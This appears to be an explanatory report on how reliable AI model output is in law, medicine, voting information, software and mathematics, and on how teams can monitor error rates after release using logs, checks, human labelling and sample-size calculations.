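A good check can make up for a weak model. Suppose a model writes faulty code in 20% of tasks and tests catch 95% of the faults, leaving undetected faults in 1% of tasks. If another model makes a serious error in 4% of patient summaries and busy doctors notice half of those errors, undetected errors remain in 2% of summaries. The coding model is wrong five times as often, but its output is safer to use after checking because undetected errors are half as common, and medical errors also do more harm.

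### Legal research tools

Law does badly on most of the five questions. Textbooks cover the famous doctrines, but a county court's local rules appear in few places. Legislatures and courts change the law, and the right answer depends on the jurisdiction. Software can confirm that a case exists, but someone has to read it to find out whether it supports the argument. An error can lose a client's case and get the lawyer fined.

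*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of AI in legal research, which began in 2024 and covered tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, counting both false answers and answers their cited sources did not support.

These tools search a legal database before they write, so their sources are usually real. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, a plain-language account of the study, explains that errors can arise when the software searches for documents or when the model writes from them. In one example, a tool applied the "undue burden" test for abortion laws, although the US Supreme Court had overruled the case behind that test in 2022. Thousands of documents discuss the test, most of them from the decades when it was still valid. When the law changes, a large number of older documents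 can therefore make an error more likely.

People still quote the range as if it were current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gave it in the present tense in June 2026. The study remains good evidence that adding search doesn't eliminate hallucinations, but the tools have had two years to improve, so it is poor evidence of their error rates today. HalluHard's legal results are newer, from late-2025 models with web search, but they are shares of claims and can't be compared with a share of questions.

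### Whole legal tasks

Legal work often consists of long documents. In May 2026, Harvey, a company that sells AI software to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark to test this kind of work. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) explain in *Open-Sourcing Harvey’s Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* that the tasks imitate the way large firms assign work. The model gets an instruction and a client's files and must produce a document that a lawyer could review.

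LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task, based on a fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to read eight contracts and several other documents, find the clauses that apply when the company changes hands, assess the risks and draft a memo for the board. The 57 grading criteria cover nine legal issues planted in the files. The task counts as complete only if the memo meets all 57.

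Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, has published recent results. These are four of them:

| Model | Criteria met | Tasks with every criterion met |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 4 Max | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Muse Ember | 95.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.6% | 16.3% |

A model that meets 96.3% of criteria would fail about two of the 57 in the example. A lawyer could fix those two in an hour, but finding them requires checking all 57, which may take nearly as long as writing the memo.

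Small differences in the first column also produce large differences in the second. Gemini 4 Argon meets only 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than GPT-6.2 Astra but completes two thirds more tasks. The second column also depends on how failures are spread across documents. Muse Ember meets slightly fewer criteria than Qwen 4 Max but completes more tasks, presumably because its failures fall in fewer documents.

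None of these figures is a hallucination rate, because a memo can fail without stating anything false, for example by overlooking a clause or recommending the wrong next step. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own version on 120 private tasks, also gives no partial credit, so a memo that fails one criterion by inventing a clause scores the same as one that fails by missing a real clause. The invented clause may be worse for the client, because a board could approve a purchase based on it, even if the memo got 56 other points right.

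### Citations that exist but don't support the argument

Automatic checkers are best at catching the legal errors that are already easiest to find. *Benchmarking Legal Hallucination Detection* tested them on excerpts from legal briefs with planted errors. The best system reliably caught nonexistent cases and case names that didn't match the citation. It struggled with wrong page references, altered quotations and misdescribed rulings.

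The researchers planted these errors, but citation checks in other fields showed the same pattern. As newer models invent fewer cases, misdescribed rulings will probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors. A law firm that checks only whether cited cases exist will then catch a shrinking share of its mistakes.

### What a count of court cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains a public list of court decisions about hallucinated material. It has grown quickly:

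| Date | Decisions listed | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 |

The 2025 counts come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), the June 2026 count from *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), and the latest count from Vaquill, a company that writes about legal AI. The list's growth sped up in 2025 but was steady between December 2025 and October 2026.

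The list shows that people keep submitting hallucinated material to courts and that judges notice some of it. It also provides real examples for testing a citation checker. Vaquill recommends reading it as a risk manager would, to learn who gets caught, which tools the court orders name and how judges respond.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings involved AI. If twice as many lawyers used AI and each made half as many mistakes, the number of new cases would stay the same. The list covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin explains that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger. A case can appear only if a judge notices the problem and writes about it. The list also includes some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it.

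Growth in the list could come from worse filings, more use of AI, more suspicious opponents or a more thorough search for decisions. The US accounts for 1,492 of the 2,184 entries, or 68%, but it has many lawsuits and publishes many of its rulings online. A ruling may come months after the filing, so new entries partly reflect last year's models, or free tools that lawyers should not have used. The steady stream of cases is therefore compatible with reports that the newest models almost never invent references.

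### Summaries of hospital records

General medical knowledge is widely documented, but the output of many medical products has to include facts about one patient. Those facts can change from day to day and exist only in the patient's record, so checking them requires reading it. A mistake can lead to the wrong treatment.

Bodanki and colleagues studied such a product in an August 2026 preprint, which Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises. The tool, Epic IP Insights, writes summaries inside the record software of a group of seven hospitals. The researchers collected 706 of its summaries from 445 patient encounters, split them into single facts and built an AI agent to detect hallucinated ones. They used 30 summaries to develop this detector, 5 to compare it with doctors' judgements and the other 671 to estimate the error rate. The detector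 flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 facts in those 671 summaries as hallucinated.

The 11.79% is a percentage of facts, not of summaries. The average summary contained about 60 facts, of which the detector flagged about seven, but the errors may be concentrated in a few bad summaries that the hospital could identify and withhold. The percentage also gives a wrong date for an old X-ray the same weight as a penicillin allergy reported as "no known allergies".

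Yesil Science concludes that the tool fabricated nearly one fact in eight, but the evidence shows only that a detector flagged that many. The detector agreed with doctors on 96.95% of the 295 facts in the five validation summaries. If about 12% of those facts were wrong, however, a detector that never flagged anything would have agreed with the doctors on 88% of them. The detector and the doctors disagreed on about 3% of facts, which is large compared with the error rate being measured. If every disagreement was a false alarm, the true rate in the main sample might be about 9%, and if every one was a missed error, it might be about 15%. Five summaries are too few to narrow this range.

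### What a hospital summary leaves out

The same tool used an average of only 5.8% of the notes available for each patient. Some selection is sensible, since hospital notes repeat one another and many no longer matter. But if an allergy appears only in an unused note, the summary can't include it, and checking the facts in the summary won't reveal the omission.

Repeating the task gave further evidence that the tool's selection of facts was unstable. The researchers compared the first and second versions of 385 summaries, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. The two versions in the other pairs don't necessarily contradict each other, because they can include different true facts. But a doctor who reads one version doesn't know what the other would have included.

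Clinicians seem to have noticed the problem. In a survey, 97.8% found the tool easy to use, but only 45.9% were comfortable relying on it with little checking. A hospital would learn almost nothing about whether to trust the summaries by measuring satisfaction with the interface.

The 11.79% doesn't include omissions from the summaries, so a hospital should count those too, as Wu and colleagues did for medical advice.

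### When an AI note becomes the source

Many doctors now use AI both to write notes and to summarise them, so an error in an AI-written note can carry over into a summary. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested this by adding synthetic AI-written notes to MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records that predates language models, and having models summarise the records. The summaries included possible diagnoses that the record didn't support, even though the added notes had hedged them, and standard measures of summary quality didn't detect the change.

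The size of this effect is uncertain. A clinician on the research team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and agreed with the automatic evaluator on 22 of them, but judged only 14 of the 24 added diagnoses to be unsupported. The records also came from a controlled test, not from the mixture of human and AI notes that hospitals have today.

Any product that checks claims against a record can pass an error that an AI wrote into that record. Suppose an AI scribe writes "possible heart failure" after a patient mentions swollen ankles, and a later summary lists heart failure among the patient's conditions. A strict checker may flag that the summary dropped the word "possible". If the summary keeps the word, the checker will find the diagnosis in the record and pass it. Record software can reduce the risk by marking which notes an AI wrote, so that the checker can look for a test result or an examination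 that supports the diagnosis.

### Voting rules

Voting rules fail two of the five questions badly, though public information seems easier than medicine because governments publish it for everyone. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a test of six models, points out that the rules differ between American states, and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. A voter who gets the wrong deadline can't fix the mistake afterwards.

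Innovating for the Public Good, a US nonprofit, commissioned a test of seven chatbots before the November 2026 midterm elections. Its founder reports interim results from about 152,000 answers on 63 close races in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026). The researchers used Google's autocomplete suggestions word for word as their questions, so the questions resemble what voters type. NPR covered the test in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026).

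In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics gave a wrong or outdated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. For one Michigan district, for example, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. If all seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four must have averaged about 7%. The overall average of 14% is therefore too high for most of the chatbots and far too low for Claude and Copilot.

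The chatbots refused, failed or gave no answer on 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An error rate that covers only the answers given would not show this difference.

### The companies' replies

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) collects the companies' responses to NPR. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the nonprofit ran part of its research through an API, the interface developers use to build products on a model. The nonprofit replied that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers and found them comparable. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

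After an NPR reporter pressed five chatbots to recommend candidates, OpenAI objected that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. This is a fair criticism of that experiment, but it doesn't apply to the separate one on voting deadlines, which used ordinary questions.

Anthropic's reply matters more to engineers than to voters. Even if Claude does better on its website than through the API, a company that builds a voting assistant through the API doesn't get the website's extra safeguards, so it has to test its own product rather than rely on tests of the website.

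### Why other studies found very different rates

*Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, September 2026) reported a study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. An earlier study by the States United Democracy Center found that factual error rates had fallen to 0% by the winter of 2026, from 8.2% for ChatGPT and 6.9% for Google's AI the previous autumn.

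Much of the disagreement arises because the studies counted different things. The States United figure covers only verifiable factual errors. In the same study, ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates in nearly 90% of its answers about governors' races. An incomplete list can mislead voters about who is running even if it contains no false statement.

A product can also have a low error rate because it answers less. According to States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections*, Google's AI began replacing written summaries with lists of links around 2 February 2026, more often for elections than for other subjects. A list of links contains hardly any statements that could be wrong. Sending voters to official pages may well be the right decision, but it doesn't show that the model has learned election rules.

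OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now draws on data from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles voting rules with state and local officials and monitors them for changes. This addresses the cause of the errors, because the model no longer has to rely on its memory or on a web search happening to find the right page. It still has to identify the right county and copy the date correctly, but software can check both. The same design would help with the outdated and England-only answers that Full Fact found in Britain.

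### Why programmers can use a model they don't trust

Software and mathematics differ from the other domains mainly in how well people can check the output. A programmer can test a function by running it, without knowing how the model produced it. But tests can't cover every input, since even a 16-byte input has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3 × 10³⁸, far more than any computer could try.

A formal proof covers every case. It consists of a precise statement and a series of steps, written in a language such as Lean or Rocq. A small program called a proof checker checks that each step follows from definitions, basic assumptions or earlier steps according to fixed rules, and it rejects the whole proof if one step fails. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that hallucination does no harm here, because the checker rejects any nonsense the model writes and the model has to try again. Users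 don't have to trust the model, but they do have to trust the checker and understand the statement being proved.

Writing such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to check for crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) (in Russian), the method turned existing tests into formal statements, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 MB could make the test program fail.

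The proofs run to about 180 million lines, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. No person could review that much text, but the checker makes human review unnecessary. Trying to prove the programs safe also exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. A failed proof attempt can also be useful, because it may point to the input that breaks the program.

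### The property proved may not be the one wanted

A checked proof guarantees exactly what its statement covers. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the Anthropic project's proofs apply to 239 specified starting points in the libraries and to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (conditions that the programmer wrote into the code). A date library could meet these guarantees and still turn 3 April into 4 March.

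A compression library written in Lean has a more ambitious guarantee. kirancodes, a programming blog, quotes its main theorem, which applies to any data under one gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data)) = data

This is close to what most people want from a compression program. But the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that returned its input unchanged when compressing and decompressing would also satisfy it. The theorem also covers only files that the library itself compressed, not damaged or malicious ones. Compressed size and the handling of such files would each need a separate theorem.

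Specifications omit some requirements because nobody thought to write them down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) studies logic bugs, in which software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. For example, an online shop might accept the same voucher twice. Such bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The researchers tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Models are therefore useful for review, but a review that finds nothing doesn't prove that the software follows the rule.

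A proof may also cover a description of the program, not the program itself. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model write formal versions of a software kit and got 16 proposed fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, call this good news but argue that it doesn't show the code is correct. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have a commercial interest in this argument. But Wayne, who teaches one of the formal languages involved, agrees in *What TLA+ can and can't check* (2026) that a correct design doesn't automatically produce correct code. Anthropic's library proofs avoid this gap because they cover the compiled program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that people mean many things by "formally verified" and that systems with that label still have bugs.

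A team should therefore ask for the theorem itself rather than rely on the label. Someone who knows what the product is for should restate the theorem in ordinary language and try to think of a bad program that would satisfy it. The do-nothing compressor, for example, takes a minute to find and shows what the theorem leaves out.

### Mathematics

The gap is usually smaller in mathematics, because the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on what it means. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems, but the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. To rely on the result, a mathematician has to read that line in Lean, along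 with the definitions it uses, and can leave the rest to the checker. When Andrew Wiles published the original proof in 1995, experts needed months to verify its 129 pages.

Translating a statement into Lean can still go wrong. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for non-negative whole numbers, so a formula with a minus sign may not mean what it would on paper. A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, which makes the theorem worthless because any conclusion follows from them. The checker still accepts it because every step of the proof is valid. Reading the statement, listing its assumptions and trying it on one or two known examples will catch most of these mistakes.

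Proof checkers can't verify a proof written in ordinary prose. A model can write five pages that look like a proof but contain one false step, and a reader has to follow every line to find it. Proofs from the same model can therefore deserve almost complete trust if a checker has accepted them, but very little otherwise.

### Ratings for specific tasks

The ratings below are judgements based on the five questions and the evidence above, not measured error rates. *High* means a user can rely on the output once it passes the check in the last column. *Medium* means the user should see the source and confirm anything important. *Low* means a qualified person should check the whole output before anyone acts on it.

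| Domain | Task | Trust | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Confirm that a cited case exists | High | A database lookup settles it, apart from gaps in coverage |
| Law | Explain a well-known doctrine | Medium | Widely documented, but courts may have changed it and it varies by place |
| Law | Summarise one contract, quoting the clauses | Medium | Exact quotations are easy to check, but missing clauses are not |
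| Law | Find precedents for a court filing | Low | A real case may not support the argument, and someone has to read it to know |
| Law | Draft a full memo from a client's files | Low | The leading model met every criterion on only 27% of Harvey's tasks |
| Medicine | Retrieve one test result and display the original entry | High | The user can compare the two at a glance, including the patient's name and the date |
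| Medicine | Explain a common illness in general terms | Medium | Widely documented, but the advice may not fit the patient |
| Medicine | Summarise a whole hospital record | Low | A detector flagged 12% of facts in one tool's summaries, and the tool used 6% of the notes |
| Medicine | Recommend a treatment | Low | It depends on the patient, experts disagree and omissions can do severe harm |
| Public information | Explain how a long-standing voting system works | Medium | Well documented and slow to change, but local exceptions are common |
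| Public information | Give a voting deadline from official, maintained data | Medium | The source is reliable, but the product has to pick the right place and election |
| Public information | Give a voting deadline from memory or a general search | Low | Rules change and vary by place, and a missed deadline is final |
| Software | Write a small function with thorough, independent tests | High | Running the tests is cheap, though the trust extends only to what they cover |
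| Software | Prove that a program can't crash | High | The checker settles it for the stated inputs and conditions |
| Software | Write payment or login code that nobody reviews | Low | Logic bugs rarely trigger automatic checks, and attackers look for them |
| Mathematics | Do arithmetic that software recomputes | High | The check is exact, provided that the input figures are right |
| Mathematics | Prove a short statement in Lean | High | A person has to check only the statement, its definitions and its assumptions |
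| Mathematics | Write a long proof in ordinary prose | Low | One false step can invalidate it, and finding that step takes an expert |

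## Monitoring reliability after release

A model's output on a task may deserve high trust at launch but not six months later, because the model, the documents and the users all change. So a team has to keep measuring errors after release and record enough information about each answer to trace an error to its cause.

### What to record for each answer

Suppose an employee reports that the assistant gave the wrong notice period. The search may have returned an old handbook, the model may have misread the current one, or a check may have failed to run. To find out which, the team needs a record of:

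- the question and the earlier turns of the conversation
- the text of the passages the model received, with each document's version and date
- the exact model version, prompt version and settings
- any tool calls and their results
- the checks that ran, their versions, their scores and the thresholds in force
- the answer the model wrote and the answer the user saw, which differ if software removed a claim
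- the domain, the language and the interface, since a test through one interface may not apply to another, as the dispute over Claude's voting answers showed.

Logs need to include the text of the retrieved passages, because someone may later edit a linked page. The passages also have to be stored where the checks can read them. According to Langfuse, its judge models can read only the data stored on the record they are grading, so they can't check an answer against retrieved text in a different record.

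The record should also distinguish an answer that passed a check from one that nobody could check. vLLM's HaluGate attaches this information to each response, along with the flagged phrases and a severity level. These records will contain personal information, so the team should limit who can read them and decide when to delete them.

### Fast checks, judge models and people

Langfuse recommends running the cheapest checks on all traffic and using the results to decide which answers get more expensive checks. One free check flags any number in the answer that appears nowhere in the retrieved text. It raises false alarms when the model has added up a total or rewritten a date, but these matter little if a flag only sends the answer to a judge model. The judge grades every flagged answer and a random sample of the rest. Langfuse says judging 5% to 10% of traffic is usually enough to see a trend.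 People then review the answers where mistakes would be serious.

Langfuse's scores arrive after the user has received the answer, so they can reveal a problem but can't block the answer. A check that blocks answers must run inside the product, and HaluGate is fast enough to do this. It can block an answer, add a warning or only log the result. A team that starts with the log-only setting can count how many correct answers a new check would have blocked.

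### Why people must also label unflagged answers

If people review only flagged answers, they never see the errors that the checks missed. *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases* describes the same problem in medicine. Eye specialists don't review the images that the AI classifies as negative, so nobody later in the process can catch a disease it missed.

Take the detector from the earlier example, which has a 10% false-alarm rate in a product where 4% of answers are wrong. Suppose its recall falls from 80% to 40% because the model has started making a new kind of error:

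| Per 10,000 answers | Recall 80% | Recall 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged | 320 | 160 |
| Right answers flagged | 960 | 960 |
| Wrong answers not flagged | 80 | 240 |
| Error rate among unflagged answers | 0.9% | 2.7% |

A team that labels only flagged answers would miss that three times as many errors now reach users unflagged. It would see confirmed errors fall by half and might think the product had improved.

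With labels from both groups, the team can estimate the overall rate:

overall error rate = share flagged × error rate among flagged + share unflagged × error rate among unflagged

Suppose the detector flags 12.8% of answers. People label 200 flagged answers and find 50 wrong, and label 600 unflagged ones and find 6 wrong. The overall error rate is 0.128 × 25% + 0.872 × 1%, or about 4.1%. Flagged errors make up 3.2 of those 4.1 points, so the detector's recall is about 79%. But the 95% Wilson interval for 6 errors in 600 is 0.5% to 2.2%, so recall could be from about 63% to 89% even if the error rate among flagged answers were exact.

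### How many answers to label each week

Suppose 1% of unflagged answers are normally wrong, and the team wants to notice if this rises to 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each week and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. With p₀ as the normal rate and p₁ as the higher one, the usual approximation for the number of labels is:

n = [1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

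This gives about 790 answers. Exact binomial probabilities are safer when errors are this rare, and they give about 850, with an alarm at 14 or more errors. At a 1% error rate, the team would expect 8.5 errors and trigger the alarm by chance in about one week in twenty. At 2%, it would expect 17 errors and trigger the alarm about 80% of the time.

The calculation assumes that earlier data firmly establish the 1% error rate, that the answers are a random sample with independent errors, that the higher rate lasts all week and that labellers notice every error. If they miss 30% of errors, the observed rate rises only from 0.7% to 1.4%, and the team needs about 1,200 labels.

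Few teams can label 850 answers a week in every domain. With 200 labels and an alarm at five errors, a team has only a 37% chance of noticing the rise in a given week. Pooling a little over four weeks of labels would raise that to about 80%, but the problem might then go unnoticed for a month. Larger changes take far fewer labels to detect. About 110 labels, with an alarm at four errors, give an 80% chance of noticing a jump from 1% to 5%. A sensible compromise is to check a small weekly sample for sudden failures and a monthly total for gradual ones.

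### What caused the change

The pattern of a change often suggests its cause:

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | A sudden shift in several domains, often in answer length and abstentions too | Run the same questions on both versions |
| New documents | More errors in answers that used those documents, though support checks may still pass | Group the errors by document |
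| Changed prompt | A sudden shift on the day of the change, often in abstentions or format | Run the same questions with both prompts |
| New kinds of user | The overall rate moves but the rates within domains barely do | Compare the mix of domains and languages |
| Changed judge model | The judge's error rate jumps but the human one doesn't | Run both judges on the same stored answers |

For example, suppose a round of redundancies raises the share of employment-law questions put to the employee assistant from 5% to 15% and lowers the share of handbook questions from 80% to 70%. The overall error rate rises from 3.2% to 5.0%, although the assistant is no worse in any domain. New users can also ask harder questions within a domain, so each domain's error rate may change too and needs to be checked.

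Two checks make it easier to tell whether the product or the judge has changed. One runs a fixed set of questions through the product every week, and the other has the judge regrade a fixed set of stored answers.

Errors can also rise without any change to the product, because a law or a price has changed. The weekly questions won't reveal these errors if their reference answers are also out of date. Each reference answer therefore needs a date and someone responsible for reviewing it.

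### Replacing a model

A new model can do better on average and worse where it matters. Suppose one cuts the handbook error rate from 2% to 1% but raises the employment-law rate from 20% to 28%. With the original mix of questions, the overall rate falls from 3.2% to 2.8%. The team should therefore go through these steps before switching:

1. *Rerun the labelled set.* Give both models the same questions, documents and settings. The old labels describe the old model's answers, so people have to label the new ones, preferably with both models' answers mixed together and unmarked.
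2. *Compare by domain*, including the edge-case pairs. Count omissions and abstentions as well as false statements.
3. *Recalibrate the thresholds*, because a score of 90% may mean something different for the new model. A probe that reads the old model's activations needs retraining.
4. *Release to a fraction of users*, perhaps 5%, chosen at random. Keep the old version ready, and decide in advance which results would bring it back.
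5. *Increase the share in stages* while the weekly labelling continues.

Releasing a version to 5% of users exposes large failures more reliably than small ones. Both versions' error rates are now uncertain, so the team would need about 1,800 labelled answers from each to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% rate with the same certainty as before.

Automated tests can reject a bad version early, but their results need checking too. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) compares a release gate, which passes or fails an application based on automatic tests, with two people who judged 60 of the same cases. The two people agreed on 83% of cases, with a kappa of 0.36. The gate's results matched one person's judgments on 67% of cases (kappa 0.17) and the other's on 63% (kappa 0.00, the level of chance). Some of the disagreement may arise because the gate also tests things such as data formats,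 but a gate like this shouldn't be the only basis for approving a release.

### How often reviewers miss errors

All of this depends on people noticing errors, and experiments suggest they often don't. PCMedProject's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four drafts contained errors, and the doctors missed about two thirds of them.

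This changes the confidence level below which a review is worth paying for. In the earlier example of a $2 review and a $50 error, that level was about 94% for a reviewer who caught 70% of errors. It falls to 88% if the reviewer catches only a third.

Doctors trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% of them did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Doctors offered error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, while those offered suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases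 averaged 73.3%. The difference was probably larger on the three cases with planted errors, because the averages also include the three without.

### When most answers are right

Reviewers of a good product see mostly correct answers, which seems to make them worse at spotting wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

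A visible mistake may restore reviewers' attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent whose work sometimes contained a hidden defect. They resolved 12 of 24 defects that came immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small. People who had missed a defect often expressed high confidence, so asking reviewers how sure they are won't identify the careless ones.

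*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) studied people who sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and normal. When 10% of the images were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A majority vote of seven people missed even more, because when each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, the majority is even more likely to miss it.

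The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 users of a labelling app, where 20% of the unlabelled images were cancerous. The app mixed in images with known answers and told users whether they had got those right. Misses fell when half of the known images were cancerous instead of 20%, though false alarms rose. Asking for a probability instead of yes or no also helped. When 20% of the known images were cancerous, combined yes-or-no votes missed 28% of cancerous cells. Combined probabilities, recalibrated with the same two-number formula that converts a detector's score, missed about 9%, with about 3% false alarms.

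The results come from cell images rather than text, but they suggest that labellers may miss errors in the weekly sample of unflagged answers, where only one answer in a hundred may be wrong. A team can mix these answers with flagged ones and known past errors, without marking which is which, and tell labellers afterwards how they did on the known errors. This also measures how many errors each labeller misses, though the measured rate may be too low. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* notes that a test set with unusually many cancers may make readers more vigilant than they are in routine screening.

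### Warnings, sources and confidence figures

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people use AI advice and found that general warnings about hallucinations had the weakest and most mixed effects. Telling people where a system tends to fail looked more promising. In *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025), people judged answers containing many hallucinations with 81% accuracy when the warning was specific to the answer, 69% with a standard warning and 56% with no warning.

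Displayed sources help, but less than a product team might hope. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often people reached the right answer when the model's answer was wrong:

| Shown with the wrong answer | People who answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Sources only | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 23.1% |
| Neither | 21.8% |
| Explanation only | 17.2% |

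The sources in this experiment were real and mostly relevant, but about two thirds of people answered incorrectly. An explanation on its own seems to have made the wrong answer more convincing.

The evidence on confidence figures is mixed. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Showing the model's uncertainty did not improve people's accuracy, which was 66% without it and 62% to 65% with it. Highlighting uncertain words raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. People checked less when shown uncertainty for each step of the argument, clicking on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% when shown none.

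A different design worked better for doctors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 doctors to see ChatGPT's suggestions either alone or with its accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on the average rating from three models of different families. The doctors who saw the benchmark accuracy and traffic lights scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

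One plausible reason for the difference is that the traffic light came from other models, while GPT-4o-mini's figures reflected its own confidence, which was often misplaced. But the participants and tasks also differed, and the trial can't show which of the two additions helped. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), which tested disclaimers and highlighting on two tasks, warns that results from one task may not apply to another. A team should test its own display with real wrong answers and measure how many of them people correct, rather than how many people say the display is useful.

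### Why complaints undercount errors

Users report an error only if they notice it, care about it and take the time to report it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied 368,644 replies to chatbot answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Only 28.7% of the replies asked for support or disputed the answer. The study leaves out answers that received no reply, can't detect people who silently checked elsewhere, and doesn't record whether the disputed answers were wrong.

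Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 monthly answers are wrong, and users notice 30% of those errors and report 5% of the ones they notice. The team would receive 15 complaints a month. If a new feedback button doubled reporting, complaints would double with no change in errors. If the answers became more persuasive, complaints might fall because fewer users noticed the errors. Users who depend most on the answers may also be the least able to spot a mistake.

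Satisfaction scores can also mislead. In *Catch Me if You Search* (2025), showing web search results helped people detect hallucinations but lowered their opinion of the system, so a team that judged the feature by user ratings might remove it. Complaints are still worth reading because they can reveal a serious error that a small random sample would miss.

### After a serious error

Suppose the employee assistant told someone that the deadline for a legal claim was later than it was. The team should contain the problem without waiting to understand the cause. It can send all questions about deadlines to a person, restore the previous version if the error began with a release, and tell the affected employee the correct date. Publishing the correct date elsewhere may not protect the organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues discuss, a tribunal held the airline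 responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was on the same website.

To find similar cases, the team next reruns the question with the stored passages and settings, changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when the current guide replaces a 2024 edition, the team can search the logs for every answer that used the old edition. If the model misread the right page, it is more useful to search for other questions about deadlines. People should review the matching answers, including those that passed every check, and contact anyone who may have acted on a wrong one. The team leaves errors found this way, like those from complaints, out of the weekly error rate.

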